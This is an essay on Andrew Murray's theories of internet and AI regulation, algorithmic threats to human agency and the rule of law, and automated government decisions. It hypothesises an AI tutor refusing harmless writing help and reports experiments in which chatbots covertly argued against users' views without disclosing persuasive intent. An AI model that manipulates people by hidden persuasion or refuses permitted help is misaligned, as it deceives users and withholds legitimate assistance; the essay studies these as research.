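# Andrew Murray on law, human agency and the regulation of artificial intelligence

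## Murray's work and his theory of regulation

Andrew Murray is a legal scholar who studies how law and other forms of control work in digital environments. He took a law degree at Edinburgh, taught at Stirling from 1996, and in September 2000 joined the London School of Economics (LSE), where he is now Professor of Law and Dean of the Law School. His books include the student textbook *Information Technology Law* and *Almost Human* (2021), a lecture on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human agency, the capacity to act independently and make free choices. He developed his theory of regulation through his work on the internet, before he wrote about AI.

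LSE also lists Murray's practical work. He served from 2002 to 2008 as an expert in the dispute procedure of Nominet, the registry for .uk domain names, and helped to draft Saudi Arabia's e-commerce law. In 2018/19 he was specialist adviser to a House of Lords committee for its inquiry "Regulating in a Digital World". The committee recommended ten common principles for regulating online services, a new Digital Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, and a legal duty of care on services that host content from the public, enforced by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

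### The dispute over who could govern the internet

When Murray began to write, lawyers were still arguing about whether states could regulate the internet. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, angry at new American telecommunications legislation, published a "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Barlow argued that legal ideas of property, identity and movement are based on matter, and that cyberspace contains none. He concluded that governments had neither the right nor the means to rule it. Gillen (2012), in *Lawyers and Cyberspace*, classifies this view as cyber-libertarianism and notes that Barlow called the declaration's language grandiose.

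The lawyers David Johnson and David Post gave the position its legal form in the same year. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, break their case into four arguments:

- A state makes law for people it can control. If it applies that law to online activity, it also claims control over residents of other states.
- International law lets a state act on foreign conduct that has effects at home. Online activity has effects everywhere equally, so no state has a better claim than the rest.
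- Lawmakers draw their legitimacy from the consent of the governed, and foreign users have no vote.
- People are entitled to notice that a law applies to them. Online they cross no border that would give it.

Johnson and Post expected users to fill the gap by choosing among online spaces with different rules, so that customary law would develop by consent. Gillen replies that somebody has to enforce such rules. In practice, whoever runs the space holds the power to silence or exclude a user, and many users have no access to that power. Black and Murray say more bluntly that little of the libertarian argument was true, because bandwidth was scarce and fraud and death threats did real harm. These facts refute the claim that cyberspace needed no regulation, but not the argument from consent, which Murray took seriously.

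The most influential reply came from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig. In *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) recalled writing the first edition, in 1999, against the dominant belief that governments could not regulate life online. He argued that four things constrain what a person does: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means the design of software and hardware. Someone who wants to copy a song, for example, may face a penalty under copyright law, disapproval from friends, the price of a legal copy, and a software lock that makes copying impossible. Lessig thought design was the most powerful of the four online, because programmers can rewrite almost everything about a digital environment. He called legislation "East Coast code", after Washington, and software "West Coast code", after Silicon Valley. Leiser and Murray (2016) point out in *The role of non-state actors and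 institutions* that this gave considerable regulatory power to people outside the state.

### Why the regulated person is not a passive dot

Murray accepted that regulation was possible. In *The Regulation of Cyberspace* (2007) he set out four forms of control that roughly match Lessig's: hierarchy (commands from above), competition, community and design. He ranked them differently from Lessig. According to Selby's (2007) *Book Review* in the UNSW Law Journal, Murray treats hierarchy, competition and community as primary and code as subordinate to them.

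The ranking follows from Murray's view of the person being regulated. Lessig drew that person as a "pathetic dot", with the four constraints acting on it from outside. Murray objects that the dot belongs to a community of dots, and that the community produces most of the pressure. Voters and their representatives make laws, buyers and sellers set prices, and groups of people keep up norms or let them lapse. A regulated person can therefore push back through any of these channels. Murray calls this position network communitarianism. Leiser and Murray describe it as a soft form of technological determinism, in which technology guides what people do but leaves them decisions about where they end up.

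One of the book's case studies concerns tickets for Live 8, the charity concerts of July 2005. Holders of free tickets listed them for sale on eBay. The resale was legal, but many other users protested, some with hoax bids in the millions, and eBay withdrew the listings. Acting together, these users changed eBay's rules within days, which a single user would not have managed. Selby notes that Murray contrasts this case with child pornography on file-sharing networks to show how much the influence of an online community's feedback can vary.

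Murray and Lessig differ less than the picture of the dot suggests. Lessig knew that people elect legislatures, and he thought East Coast lawmakers could control West Coast programmers if they had the will. Murray's contribution is mostly about legitimacy. If authority still comes from the governed, as the libertarians had said, then a rule for a digital space needs the participation of the people in it, not just a state able to enforce it. He returned to the problem in *Rethinking the Jurisprudence of Cyberspace* (2018), written with Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary University of London. The book examines how laws can gain legitimacy in a space without physical borders, and the limits of their authority.

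### Symbiotic regulation

Murray calls his alternative to "command and control", in which an authority issues a fixed rule and punishes breaches, symbiotic regulation. Black and Murray, quoting his earlier work, write that it gives everyone involved "an opportunity to shape the evolutionary development of their environment". De Hert, in his *Review of The Regulation of Cyberspace by Andrew Murray*, reports that Murray finds the older command-and-control model disruptive and ineffective online.

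The theory behind it is autopoiesis, literally self-making, a biologists' term for the way living things produce and maintain themselves. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied it to social systems such as law or the economy, which on his account reproduce themselves through their own communications. Such a system is closed in the sense that it takes in outside events only by translating them into its own terms. Traders in a market, for example, respond to a new law as a cost or an opportunity, so the lawmaker can disturb the market but cannot dictate what it does next. In *Symbiotic regulation* (2009), a later article, Murray discusses Luhmann alongside older material on social order, going back to the English Peasants' Revolt.

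From the accounts by Gillen and by Vranaki (2008), in a review of *The Regulation of Cyberspace*, the procedure for a regulator runs roughly like this:

1. Watch how the participants communicate and look for stable patterns. Gillen compares this to modelling the movement of a school of fish without studying each fish.
2. Map the points where those patterns meet the law and the other forms of control. Murray calls the map a regulatory matrix.
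3. Use the map to predict how each participant will respond, and design a first intervention around the prediction.
4. Measure what all of them actually do, including the regulator, the regulated business and the consumer.
5. Design the next intervention to fit that feedback, and carry on, for months or years if need be.

In a paper quoted by Gillen, Murray gives the example of the music and film industries' fight against copying. The first intervention was digital rights management (DRM), software locks on media files. Consumers were unhappy, and programmers began cracking the locks. The second was legal. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act in the United States and a copyright directive in the European Union both targeted the crackers. Attention then moved from cracking to file sharing, which called for a third intervention among the file-sharing communities. Each measure changed behaviour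 that the regulator had not targeted. A regulator who judged the second measure only by the number of people cracking locks might have called it a success.

A policy forum report from SCL, the British Society for Computers and Law, describes how the industry in the same market introduced its own alternatives in Canada, most notably iTunes, after the state had largely chosen not to intervene. The same report says that laws against breaking locks had not significantly reduced illegal copying in the countries that had them. This fits Murray's approach rather well. The consumers' first response had shown that people wanted music in a form they could use freely, and a shop could meet that demand in a way that a prohibition could not.

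It also shows a weakness in the example. In Murray's sequence the regulator learns from each response, but only about how to pursue the same goal, which is to stop the copying. Gillen argues that for the relation to be truly symbiotic, lawmakers must let the feedback challenge their goals as well as their methods. She acknowledges that this is difficult for the theory, because if law is a closed system, it can hardly adopt the goals of other systems and remain law. She answers, following the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, that systems are closed only to a degree and that law already contains rules for dealing with other kinds of order.

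Vranaki's more basic complaint is that Murray neither applies the model to the problems he describes earlier in the book nor supports it with an empirical study. The DRM sequence only partly answers this. It shows that the model can describe a chain of responses in hindsight, but not that it can predict one, which is the third step of the procedure and the hard part. Murray hoped computer modelling would help with prediction. He ended the book with a chapter called "Embracing uncertainty", and according to Gillen, he saw regulators' discomfort with uncertain early steps as the main obstacle to adopting the model.

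How far the process can succeed is not quite settled either. On Gillen's reading, repeated adjustment should eventually make rules and environment fit almost perfectly. Selby reports that Murray regards every regulatory settlement as a temporary balance that new technology, a powerful newcomer or a change in a neighbouring settlement will upset. The second claim is much safer. On that view, symbiotic regulation is a continuing process of maintaining rules.

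### The model applied to an AI system

Suppose a state wants to stop pupils from handing in essays written by a chatbot, so it requires any AI tutor sold to schools to refuse to write them. This example illustrates Murray's method but is not his own.

The five participants here are the developer who trains the tutor, the school that deploys it, the pupils who use it, the standards body that writes the compliance test, and the state that makes the rule. Under command and control, the state would only check whether the tutors refuse. A regulator following Murray would also look at how everyone responded. Some pupils might switch to a general chatbot at home, which the rule doesn't cover, much as copiers moved to file sharing. The developer, wary of a fine, might make the tutor refuse harmless requests for help with a paragraph. The standards body might measure compliance by counting refusals,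 because they are easy to count, and developers would then design their tutors to do well on that measure. Schools might replace homework essays with writing in class.

The schools' response suggests that the regulator's second intervention could help them change how they assess pupils and let the tutor assist with drafts, instead of taking the more obvious step of toughening the first intervention and extending it to home chatbots. This would follow Gillen's amendment as much as Murray's original, because the feedback has changed the goal from preventing machine-written essays to ensuring that pupils learn to write. Pace is also a problem, because Murray allows months or years for a cycle of feedback, while a developer can change the tutor in weeks. The regulator may therefore be measuring responses to a product that no longer exists.

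Murray and Black partly make such an application in their joint work. They include the designers of AI among those whose behaviour a regulator must understand, along with AI itself to the extent that it shows agency.

### When a few firms dominate the network

If one company supplied nearly every school, its response would outweigh all the others, and it might well help to write the standard. If it could shape the rules alone, the opportunity for everyone to shape them would be worth little to most participants. Selby raised the general form of this objection in 2007. He thought that Murray gave too much weight to regulators who consciously design systems and too little to organised, well-funded interests that bargain with them. His example was the negotiating power of VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, when it renewed its agreement with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.

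Murray's later writing incorporates this objection more than it rebuts it. Leiser and Murray acknowledge that a technology company can alter code or hardware directly to its own advantage, and that competition authorities take a long time to deal with a dominant one. The European Commission ruled against Microsoft in 2004 and was still penalising it for non-compliance in 2008, with a fine of €899 million. Leiser and Murray contrast such companies with civil society groups. Digital Rights Ireland, a small advocacy group, won a challenge in the EU's highest court to the law that made telecoms companies retain customers' data. Weaker participants can therefore sometimes prevail, though Digital Rights Ireland needed a court with the power to bind governments.

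By 2019 Murray was more pessimistic. He and Black wrote that from about 2010 a handful of platforms that behave like "private nation states" had gained effective control of life online through contract terms, and they blamed governments for failing to regulate the structure of the internet early. That comes close to conceding Selby's point. It also means that symbiotic regulation cannot rely on feedback alone, because for participants to have a real say, a state must first stop any one of them from controlling the conversation.

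### The textbook

*Information Technology Law* first appeared in 2010, and LSE's descriptions of its later editions suggest how the subject changed. For the third edition, LSE highlights state surveillance after the Snowden disclosures, the EU's data protection regulation, the "right to be forgotten" and Bitcoin. For the fourth, published in 2019, it adds fake news and lists user-generated content, smart contracts and blockchain as future challenges. The fifth edition, published in 2023, first defines the information society and discusses how to regulate it, then covers internet governance, privacy and surveillance, intellectual property, and commerce.

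None of these descriptions mentions artificial intelligence, not even the one for the edition published two years after *Almost Human*. However, they are short and do not show what individual chapters cover. The fifth edition is the latest listed on LSE's page, which is recent enough to include a 2026 chapter by Murray.

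## How algorithms affect human agency and law

Murray's theory of regulation depends on people being able to push back against rules. In the Asser Lecture of November 2020, published as *Almost Human* (2021), he argued that algorithms weaken this ability and that law suffers as a result. He made this argument more plainly and more cautiously in an interview with Dimitri van den Meerssche of the Asser Institute, *‘The Time has Come for International Regulation on Artificial Intelligence’* (2020).

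The argument has four steps:

1. Human agency makes law. Law distils the collective agency of a society, and the rule of law is the purest form of human choice.
2. AI works by datafication, the reduction of people and situations to data values that a computer can process.
3. Datafication weakens human agency, because choices turn into calculations that people cannot follow or influence.
4. AI therefore threatens the rule of law.

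The conclusion also requires the premise that when individuals lose agency, the law they make together loses something too. Murray states the conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In the lecture, he says that AI undermines the rule of law by its "very existence and use". In the interview, he denied saying that AI "will definitely undermine the rule of law", and asked only for a political discussion of what it means when something else selects people's information for them. The stronger version implies that even a spam filter undermines the rule of law, so the weaker version is the one worth testing.

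### Law as something people make

Murray told van den Meerssche that legal philosophers of any school would agree that law comes from human knowledge, experience and communication. This follows directly from legal positivism, which holds that law is a social fact made by people and need not be moral to be law. If a parliament properly enacts a cruel tax, the tax is law. Murray named three schools and left out the natural lawyers, but he could have included them. They hold that law must answer to moral standards that people discover by reason and did not invent, so a grossly unjust rule is not law in the full sense. Part of the law would then not be a human choice, but natural lawyers since Thomas Aquinas have accepted that morality leaves most details open, such as which side of the road to drive on, and that somebody has to settle them.

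The word "collective" is more problematic. In the same interview, Murray said that commercial and investor interests had captured law in most Western democracies, and that he was probably in a minority in wanting it to reflect society's values. If he is right, "collective agency" describes what law should be, and lobbyists had already eroded some of that agency before AI arrived. The more modest premise that people make law and can answer for it still holds.

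Murray has since added support from the common law, which judges develop case by case. In *Digital Legal Agents and Access to Justice* (2026), a lecture to the City of London solicitors' company, he cites *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had fallen ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle. Lord Atkin reworked the earlier cases into a general duty to take care not to injure one's "neighbour", the kind of step Murray calls a creative leap. He quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that the life of the law had been experience and not logic, and adds that an AI system has data but no experience.

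### Datafication and the refused loan

Murray distinguishes assisted, supplementary and autonomous decision-making, which differ in how much they leave for a person to do. Examples from the interview fit each kind. In assisted decision-making, a person chooses from what the software presents, as a reader does with a social media feed. In supplementary decision-making, a person acts on the software's finding or recommendation, as a drone operator does when a system has picked out a target's phone. In autonomous decision-making, the software acts by itself, as in a self-driving car. Murray says that in the first two kinds the algorithm is "essentially sharing the decision with the human brain".

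Murray's everyday example is a bank that refuses a loan because "computer says no", a clerk's catchphrase in the British comedy series *Little Britain*. To fill in the details, suppose the applicant is a self-employed decorator who missed three payments while in hospital.

1. The form turns her life into fields such as income, debts and missed payments. It has no field for the hospital.
2. A model compares those values with the records of past borrowers and gives her 560 points. The bank lends at 600.
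3. The clerk sees the word "decline". He does not know which values made the difference and has no power to change the result.
4. She hears that the computer said no, which gives her nothing to answer.

Officially the software only supplements the clerk's decision, but in practice the clerk adds nothing, so the decision is close to autonomous. The clerk loses some agency because he cannot use his judgement, and so does the person affected, who cannot explain herself.

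How much they lose depends on what algorithmic decisions are compared with. A branch manager in 1970 could have listened to her story, but could also have turned her down for being a woman. Datafication also predates AI. Actuaries, whom Murray's summary of the lecture lists among the people AI is replacing, were turning lives into numbers centuries before computers existed.

The technology has also changed since Murray gave the lecture. Every AI system still converts its inputs into numbers, so the claim that AI works by datafication remains true. But datafication no longer has to strip out as much context. A language model can process a letter about the hospital stay, which a conventional scoring model with fixed fields cannot, although the bank decides whether to take the letter into account.

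### Raz's three conditions

Murray bases his measure of agency on the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz held that autonomous people need the mental capacity to choose, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Murray thinks algorithms affect all three conditions, and the third most of all.

On mental capacity, Murray writes that once choices become mathematical processes, human brains are "less equipped for this form of decision-making" and algorithms may replace them. But the capacity Raz asked for is the ability to form intentions and plan how to carry them out, and the decorator has that ability even if she could never calculate her own credit score.

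Murray objects that algorithms narrow users' options according to values that users cannot observe. He concedes that in a complex world algorithms may also give people more to choose from, but replies that people cannot tell what they are giving up in exchange. Raz's test makes this harder to settle, because he did not just count options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live, who can decide when to eat and when to scratch his ear but nothing of consequence. The answer will vary between services, since a video service with a million clips might fail that test while a careers site with forty good jobs might pass it.

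For Raz, coercion takes options away, whereas manipulation distorts the way a person reaches a decision or forms a preference. Murray treats the reduction and selection of data as interference of this general kind, but not every reduction of data is manipulative. A feed that exploits a user's anger to keep her scrolling clearly is. A search engine that sorts results by date is not, although it too works on data values, and neither is a railway timetable. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, usefully distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them.

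Murray sorts the effects of algorithms into four types, using two distinctions. "Internal" effects concern the choices a person makes, and "external" effects concern decisions that others make about her. "Positive" effects come from what the algorithm puts in and "negative" effects from what it leaves out, regardless of whether they are good or bad. The news feed below is Murray's example, and the other three examples were added for illustration.

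| Effect | What the algorithm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, positive | Offers choices that it has limited by values the person cannot see | A news feed promotes stories that the reader will probably like |
| Internal, negative | Removes choices before the person sees any | A job site hides vacancies that it predicts she will not apply for |
| External, positive | Makes decisions about her from data it has gathered | A lender's model scores her on her payment history |
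| External, negative | Makes decisions without data that may be more relevant | The same model ignores ten years of rent paid on time |

The positive and negative effects result from the same act, since a feed that shows ten stories leaves out all the others. The division between internal and external is more useful, and it reveals a gap in the argument. The bank may treat the decorator badly when it refuses the loan, but it does not manipulate her, because the refusal does not distort how she makes up her mind.

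Rubel, Castro and Pham's (2021) account of freedom fits the decorator's case better. They argue that people are free only if they have adequate agency and nobody dominates them, and that algorithmic systems can threaten either condition. A bank that controls something the decorator needs, and gives no reasons for its decisions, has roughly this dominating kind of power over her. Murray could adopt this account and keep his complaint without using Raz's term too broadly.

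### Librarians, newspapers and machine learning

People have always chosen from what others selected, such as the books librarians bought and the stories editors printed. When van den Meerssche put it to Murray that tools have always shaped what people can choose, Murray answered that machine learning differs in its "knowability". People can examine how radio works and decide how far to rely on it. He said they cannot do this with machine learning, because the data behind its decisions keeps changing and an accurate explanation would need constant updates. The system is also what the legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls a black box, because people can see what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. According to Murray, after two or three rounds of training even the programmers cannot say with certainty how it reaches an answer.

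That is broadly right about large neural networks but too sweeping about algorithms in general. Many models don't change until a new version is released. Many credit scores come from formulas short enough to print on a page, and applicants can't see the formula only because the lender keeps it secret. A law requiring disclosure could solve that problem, but it wouldn't explain a system that its own developers don't understand.

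A newspaper was the same for all its readers, so a rival or a subscriber could point out what it had left out, whereas a personalised feed has one reader, who has nothing to compare it with. This difference may be a better reply than opacity, since nobody could see an editor's reasoning either. Murray can therefore argue that something has changed without claiming that machine learning is unknowable. Danaher (2019), in a chapter on algorithmic tools and autonomy, also argues that some of the threats are new, and disputes the reply that people should not overestimate them.

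### Choosing to let a machine choose

Choosing to hand a decision to software is itself a decision. Gal (2017), in *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice*, calls this the "choice paradox" and approaches it by considering three reasons why choice is valuable.

One is efficiency. Gal describes a washing machine, designed by Samsung and IBM, that orders its own detergent when supplies run low. The algorithm saves time and perhaps money, and the owner loses nothing she is likely to miss. But Gal adds that the ability to choose may weaken without exercise, like a muscle, so delegating small decisions could make people worse at large ones. This would give Murray a much better argument about mental capacity than the comparison between brains and computers.

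Another reason is psychological. People shape their identity and take responsibility through their choices, although too many options can be a burden that an algorithm relieves. The last reason is political: in the liberal tradition, people should direct their own lives. Gal asks whether this requires people to make every decision themselves, or whether they can set the broad outlines and delegate the rest. For some decisions, such as choosing a partner or voting, she suggests that making the choice may matter more than getting the best result.

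Gal (2018), in *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice*, concludes that algorithmic assistants leave some of these reasons intact and may strengthen them. She sees the real conflict as between satisfying people's short-term preferences efficiently and preserving their long-term ability to form preferences at all.

Murray accepts much of this. He told van den Meerssche that giving up choice to AI was "absolutely fine with me" if people knew what they were doing and the law regulated it properly. That concession narrows the claim that datafication weakens agency to cases of uninformed or unregulated delegation, which makes it easier to defend. The concession doesn't apply to the loan example, because it was the bank that delegated the choice, not the decorator. She consented to the bank's model at most as a condition of applying.

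### From weaker choice to weaker law

Even if algorithms weaken individual choice, a further argument is needed to show that they weaken law. Murray's argument concerns politics. Legislators, judges and voters all learn about the world through software that filters information, and they make law based on what they learn. His example is populism. Someone with a little money plants a story on Facebook, people share it, and the algorithm amplifies it because it is popular. The filtering error can then affect the bodies that make law, because populist campaigns may win elections or voters may come to believe that an election was fraudulent.

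In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) base their argument on the rule of law rather than on what people read online. They define the rule of law as government by general rules, which responsible officials apply for reasons they can state, and derive two principles from it. The principle of private agency requires the state to treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves. The principle of public agency requires the community to act through officials and institutions that can show their reasoning.

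A proposal to replace general rules with "micro-directives" threatens both human agency and law. Each directive would be computed for one person in one set of circumstances and sent to her phone by what Endicott and Yeung call a "legal satnav". Instead of a 30 mph limit for everybody, each driver would receive her own limit, recalculated as she drove. The driver would become an object for the state to assess, and the state could no longer explain the substance of its demands, only require people to obey whatever the machine produced.

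Some people would welcome such a change. In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2021) describe an emerging orthodoxy that law, politics and the economy must adapt to digital governance or die, a view expressed in Japan's "Society 5.0" plan.

Endicott and Yeung's argument is tighter and narrower than Murray's. They see a danger in a particular use of data analytics by the state, and accept that other uses are compatible with the rule of law and might even support it. They think a private bank's refusal of a loan may be unfair but does not affect the rule of law, whereas a tax office that issued demands in the same way would damage it. Murray's argument covers more because he includes more in the rule of law. For Endicott and Yeung the rule of law does not guarantee democracy, but for Murray it expresses collective choice, so anything that distorts what voters believe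 can damage it. He therefore needs evidence that algorithms do distort voters' beliefs.

### The evidence on hidden persuasion

The most direct test so far goes against the simplest version of that claim. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered field experiment. The first group's chatbot argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used the same chatbot without this modification, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

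Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

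Concealing intent still helps a persuader when the conversation does take place. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The two results are compatible, probably because a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up gets few chances to argue.

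Open persuasion can have a powerful effect on people's views, but the effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI shifted views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. When they followed up with participants in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that nobody has yet found comparable effects outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology.

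These findings do not settle the question for the social media feeds in Murray's example. Unlike a chatbot, which presents arguments, a feed selects what people see, many times a day for years. The stealth experiment also covered one economic policy, not a stolen-election story that a person's friends were sharing. The political route Murray describes therefore remains unproven. The external effects he describes do not depend on persuasion, because the decorator goes without her loan whatever she believes.

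### Whether the argument needs AI to be unintelligent

Murray's earlier remark that AI was "very A and not terribly I" is now out of date. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

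This does little to weaken the argument of *Almost Human*, because datafication, secrecy and one-sided power are all possible with a crude scoring formula. If anything, more capable systems strengthen Murray's case about agency, because they make people more willing to delegate and less able to check the result.

Murray's more recent claims are more open to challenge. In his 2026 lecture, he divides legal work into what AI can do (summarise, predict, repeat and administer) and what it cannot do (weigh, decide, recognise and adjudicate). A system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis was not just repeating what mathematicians had already written. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) cites a related point from Richard Susskind, a long-standing advocate of technology in the courts, that machine learning may well generate output that "appears creative and fresh".

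Software can certify that a mathematical proof is correct, but nothing comparable can certify that Lord Atkin was right in Donoghue v Stevenson. This is a reason to be cautious about how we judge an AI's legal reasoning, but it does not show that an AI could never make a creative leap.

Murray gives a better reason in the same lecture, where he says the question is "not what AI can do but what justice requires". He thinks justice requires that people be heard, and that someone capable of empathy, wisdom and moral judgement make the decisions that affect their lives. Tasioulas likewise considers AI that would replace judges rather than merely assist them, because this makes the values at stake clearer. If being heard by another person is part of justice, a machine could write better judgments than Lord Atkin and still not be a suitable judge. Murray would then have to explain why litigants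 should accept worse judgments from a human judge.

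## Automated decisions, responsibility and legal personhood

Murray (2024), in *Automated public decision making and the need for regulation*, starts from the premise that only the state can compel people to use its services and accept its decisions. If a bank refuses the decorator a loan, she can try another bank, but she cannot apply to another state if an official stops her housing support. Automated decision-making, in which software decides something about a person or supplies the score on which an official acts, can bring bias, error and secrecy into a relationship she cannot leave. Murray therefore wants a policy on its use in public services, with enough regulatory oversight to keep the tools fair and transparent and to protect the individual.

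The contrast with private business is slightly overstated. If every lender buys its scores from the same agency, changing banks won't help the decorator either. Murray told van den Meerssche in 2020 that regulation should treat the state and private companies the same way, though he expected state uses to do most of the harm, in areas such as immigration, social housing, sickness benefits and tax.

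The state already automates a great deal. Counsel's *Good decision-making* quotes a minister who told Parliament that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, which had handled 44.46 million claims. That total does not distinguish software that assesses a claim from software that copies a date of birth into a form.

### Two ways to get it wrong

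In his 2026 lecture, Murray takes his main warning from Robodebt, Australia's automated review of welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2020. By his figures it produced more than 400,000 erroneous demands, and he notes several suicides linked to the scheme. The system spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The system then sent her a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to.

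A royal commission condemned Robodebt in 2023 and called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government. The Australian government agreed in principle, but AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the country still had no dedicated legislation. Robodebt supports Murray's case for regulation better than it supports his worries about machine learning. Its formula was simple enough to explain in two sentences, so a ban on unexplainable systems would not have applied to it.

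Murray also relies on an older study of predictive policing, where the error is harder to spot. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a crime-forecasting program, on drug offences that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. The forecasts would have exposed black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey estimates put drug use at roughly the same level in both groups. Police records reflect where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happens. If a forecast sends more officers to a district, they record more offences there, and the next forecast is more likely to pick the same district. This feedback can occur without anyone intending to discriminate. The study was a simulation, so it does not show what any police force did with the software.

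### Challenging a decision that nobody can explain

Murray's November 2025 article for the Solicitors Journal, *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability*, is about what happens when someone tries to contest an automated decision. He argues that legal systems assume decisions are intelligible, so that people who dislike a decision should still be able to understand it, challenge it and seek redress. His example is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from different public bodies to flag people as likely to commit benefit, tax or labour fraud. Murray says that when the rationale is hidden in proprietary code and inferred correlations, even judges struggle to understand what they are reviewing.

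In February 2020, judges in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation for breaching the right to private life. A main reason they gave was that the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret. A court can therefore reject a system it doesn't understand, provided the law requires the state to explain it.

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, would build on that idea. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, argues for embracing digital government. Software can apply a rule consistently across more immigration or welfare cases than any official could compare, and can leave a good audit trail. Sales also thinks it could help the state "see" each citizen more clearly, rather than as a member of a category. This is nearly the opposite of Murray's complaint that datafication strips away context. Robodebt fits Murray's description, but largely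 because somebody chose an easier calculation over one using a person's actual fortnightly earnings.

Sales accepts that the pursuit of efficiency may crowd out justice for the individual. His safeguard is judicial review, in which a court asks whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, without deciding whether it made the best choice. Judges developed this procedure for human officials and usually decide cases on written evidence. Sales suggests several changes:

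- Courts may need to order disclosure of a system's code, under confidentiality if necessary, and hear experts explain it.
- Where an official invites a person's comments before deciding, he should tell her the gist of the factors that count against her. A claimant in the decorator's position could then mention her time in hospital.
- If the public body cannot explain how its system works, the court may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to take it again.

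The last proposal answers much of Murray's article, because the state would now lose the case if it insisted on secrecy. But it helps only people who know that software was involved and can get to court. Murray cites Law Society figures from April 2025 showing that 84.9% of the population has no local legal aid provider for welfare law. One of Sales's own examples is a Home Office tool that graded visa applications by risk. The Home Office dropped it after a campaign group, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, brought a challenge. An individual applicant might never have learned that the tool existed.

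Public Law Project's *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal* would fill part of this gap with a statutory duty to tell people that a public body has used an automated tool on them, and how. The legal charity also wants public bodies to publish equality assessments and accept independent scrutiny. It draws these lessons from the Post Office, which prosecuted innocent branch managers on evidence from its faulty Horizon accounting system. The Post Office had hired independent accountants to examine Horizon but dismissed their concerns, so someone must also have the power to act on what independent reviewers find.

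Judicial review is only one of the existing tools. Yee-Fui Ng's book *Combatting the Code*, the subject of AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), also examines discrimination law, freedom of information and data protection. All of these may be harder to apply to chatbots. Sales (2025) points out that language models let civil servants without technical training bring AI into their work. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise a claim may leave no record that anyone could later disclose.

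### The human in the loop

Governments often answer such worries by promising that a person will make the final decision. With a human in the loop, a machine proposes an action and a person must approve it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Murray thinks both arrangements often reassure people more than they protect them.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In LSE's *Rise of the robots* (2017), Murray gave the example of Asiana Flight 214, which hit a seawall at San Francisco airport in 2013. The authorities said the pilots had relied on automated systems they did not fully understand, and Murray added that they had logged most of their flying hours on autopilot. He conceded in the same interview that removing humans generally makes things safer. The danger he described arises when a person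 has handed over the work to a machine but still has to step in when it goes wrong.

Murray's main example is the drone strike. American forces in Afghanistan used phone-tracking technology to locate the SIM cards of people they wanted to kill. If the system detected two wanted SIM cards close together, it had very likely found the right person. A remote operator in the United States then had to authorise the strike, but Murray said that "the human is just the biological switch that the machine is pressing." He asked van den Meerssche to imagine a 23-year-old officer who has confirmation from both the intelligence agencies and the drone that the target is genuine. Such an officer, he argued, will hardly ever disagree.

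Murray mentions one famous exception, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Murray remembers the warning as one of a massive strike, but the system had reported only five missiles. Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to be much larger and ground radar had not confirmed this one. The drone operator may have no such evidence to check the system against, only what it has already selected.

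Murray gives no figures for how often operators overrule their systems, and a low rate would be ambiguous, since people also agree with machines that are right. But broader research supports him. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of it helps to legitimise faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show that a particular form of oversight works before they rely on it.

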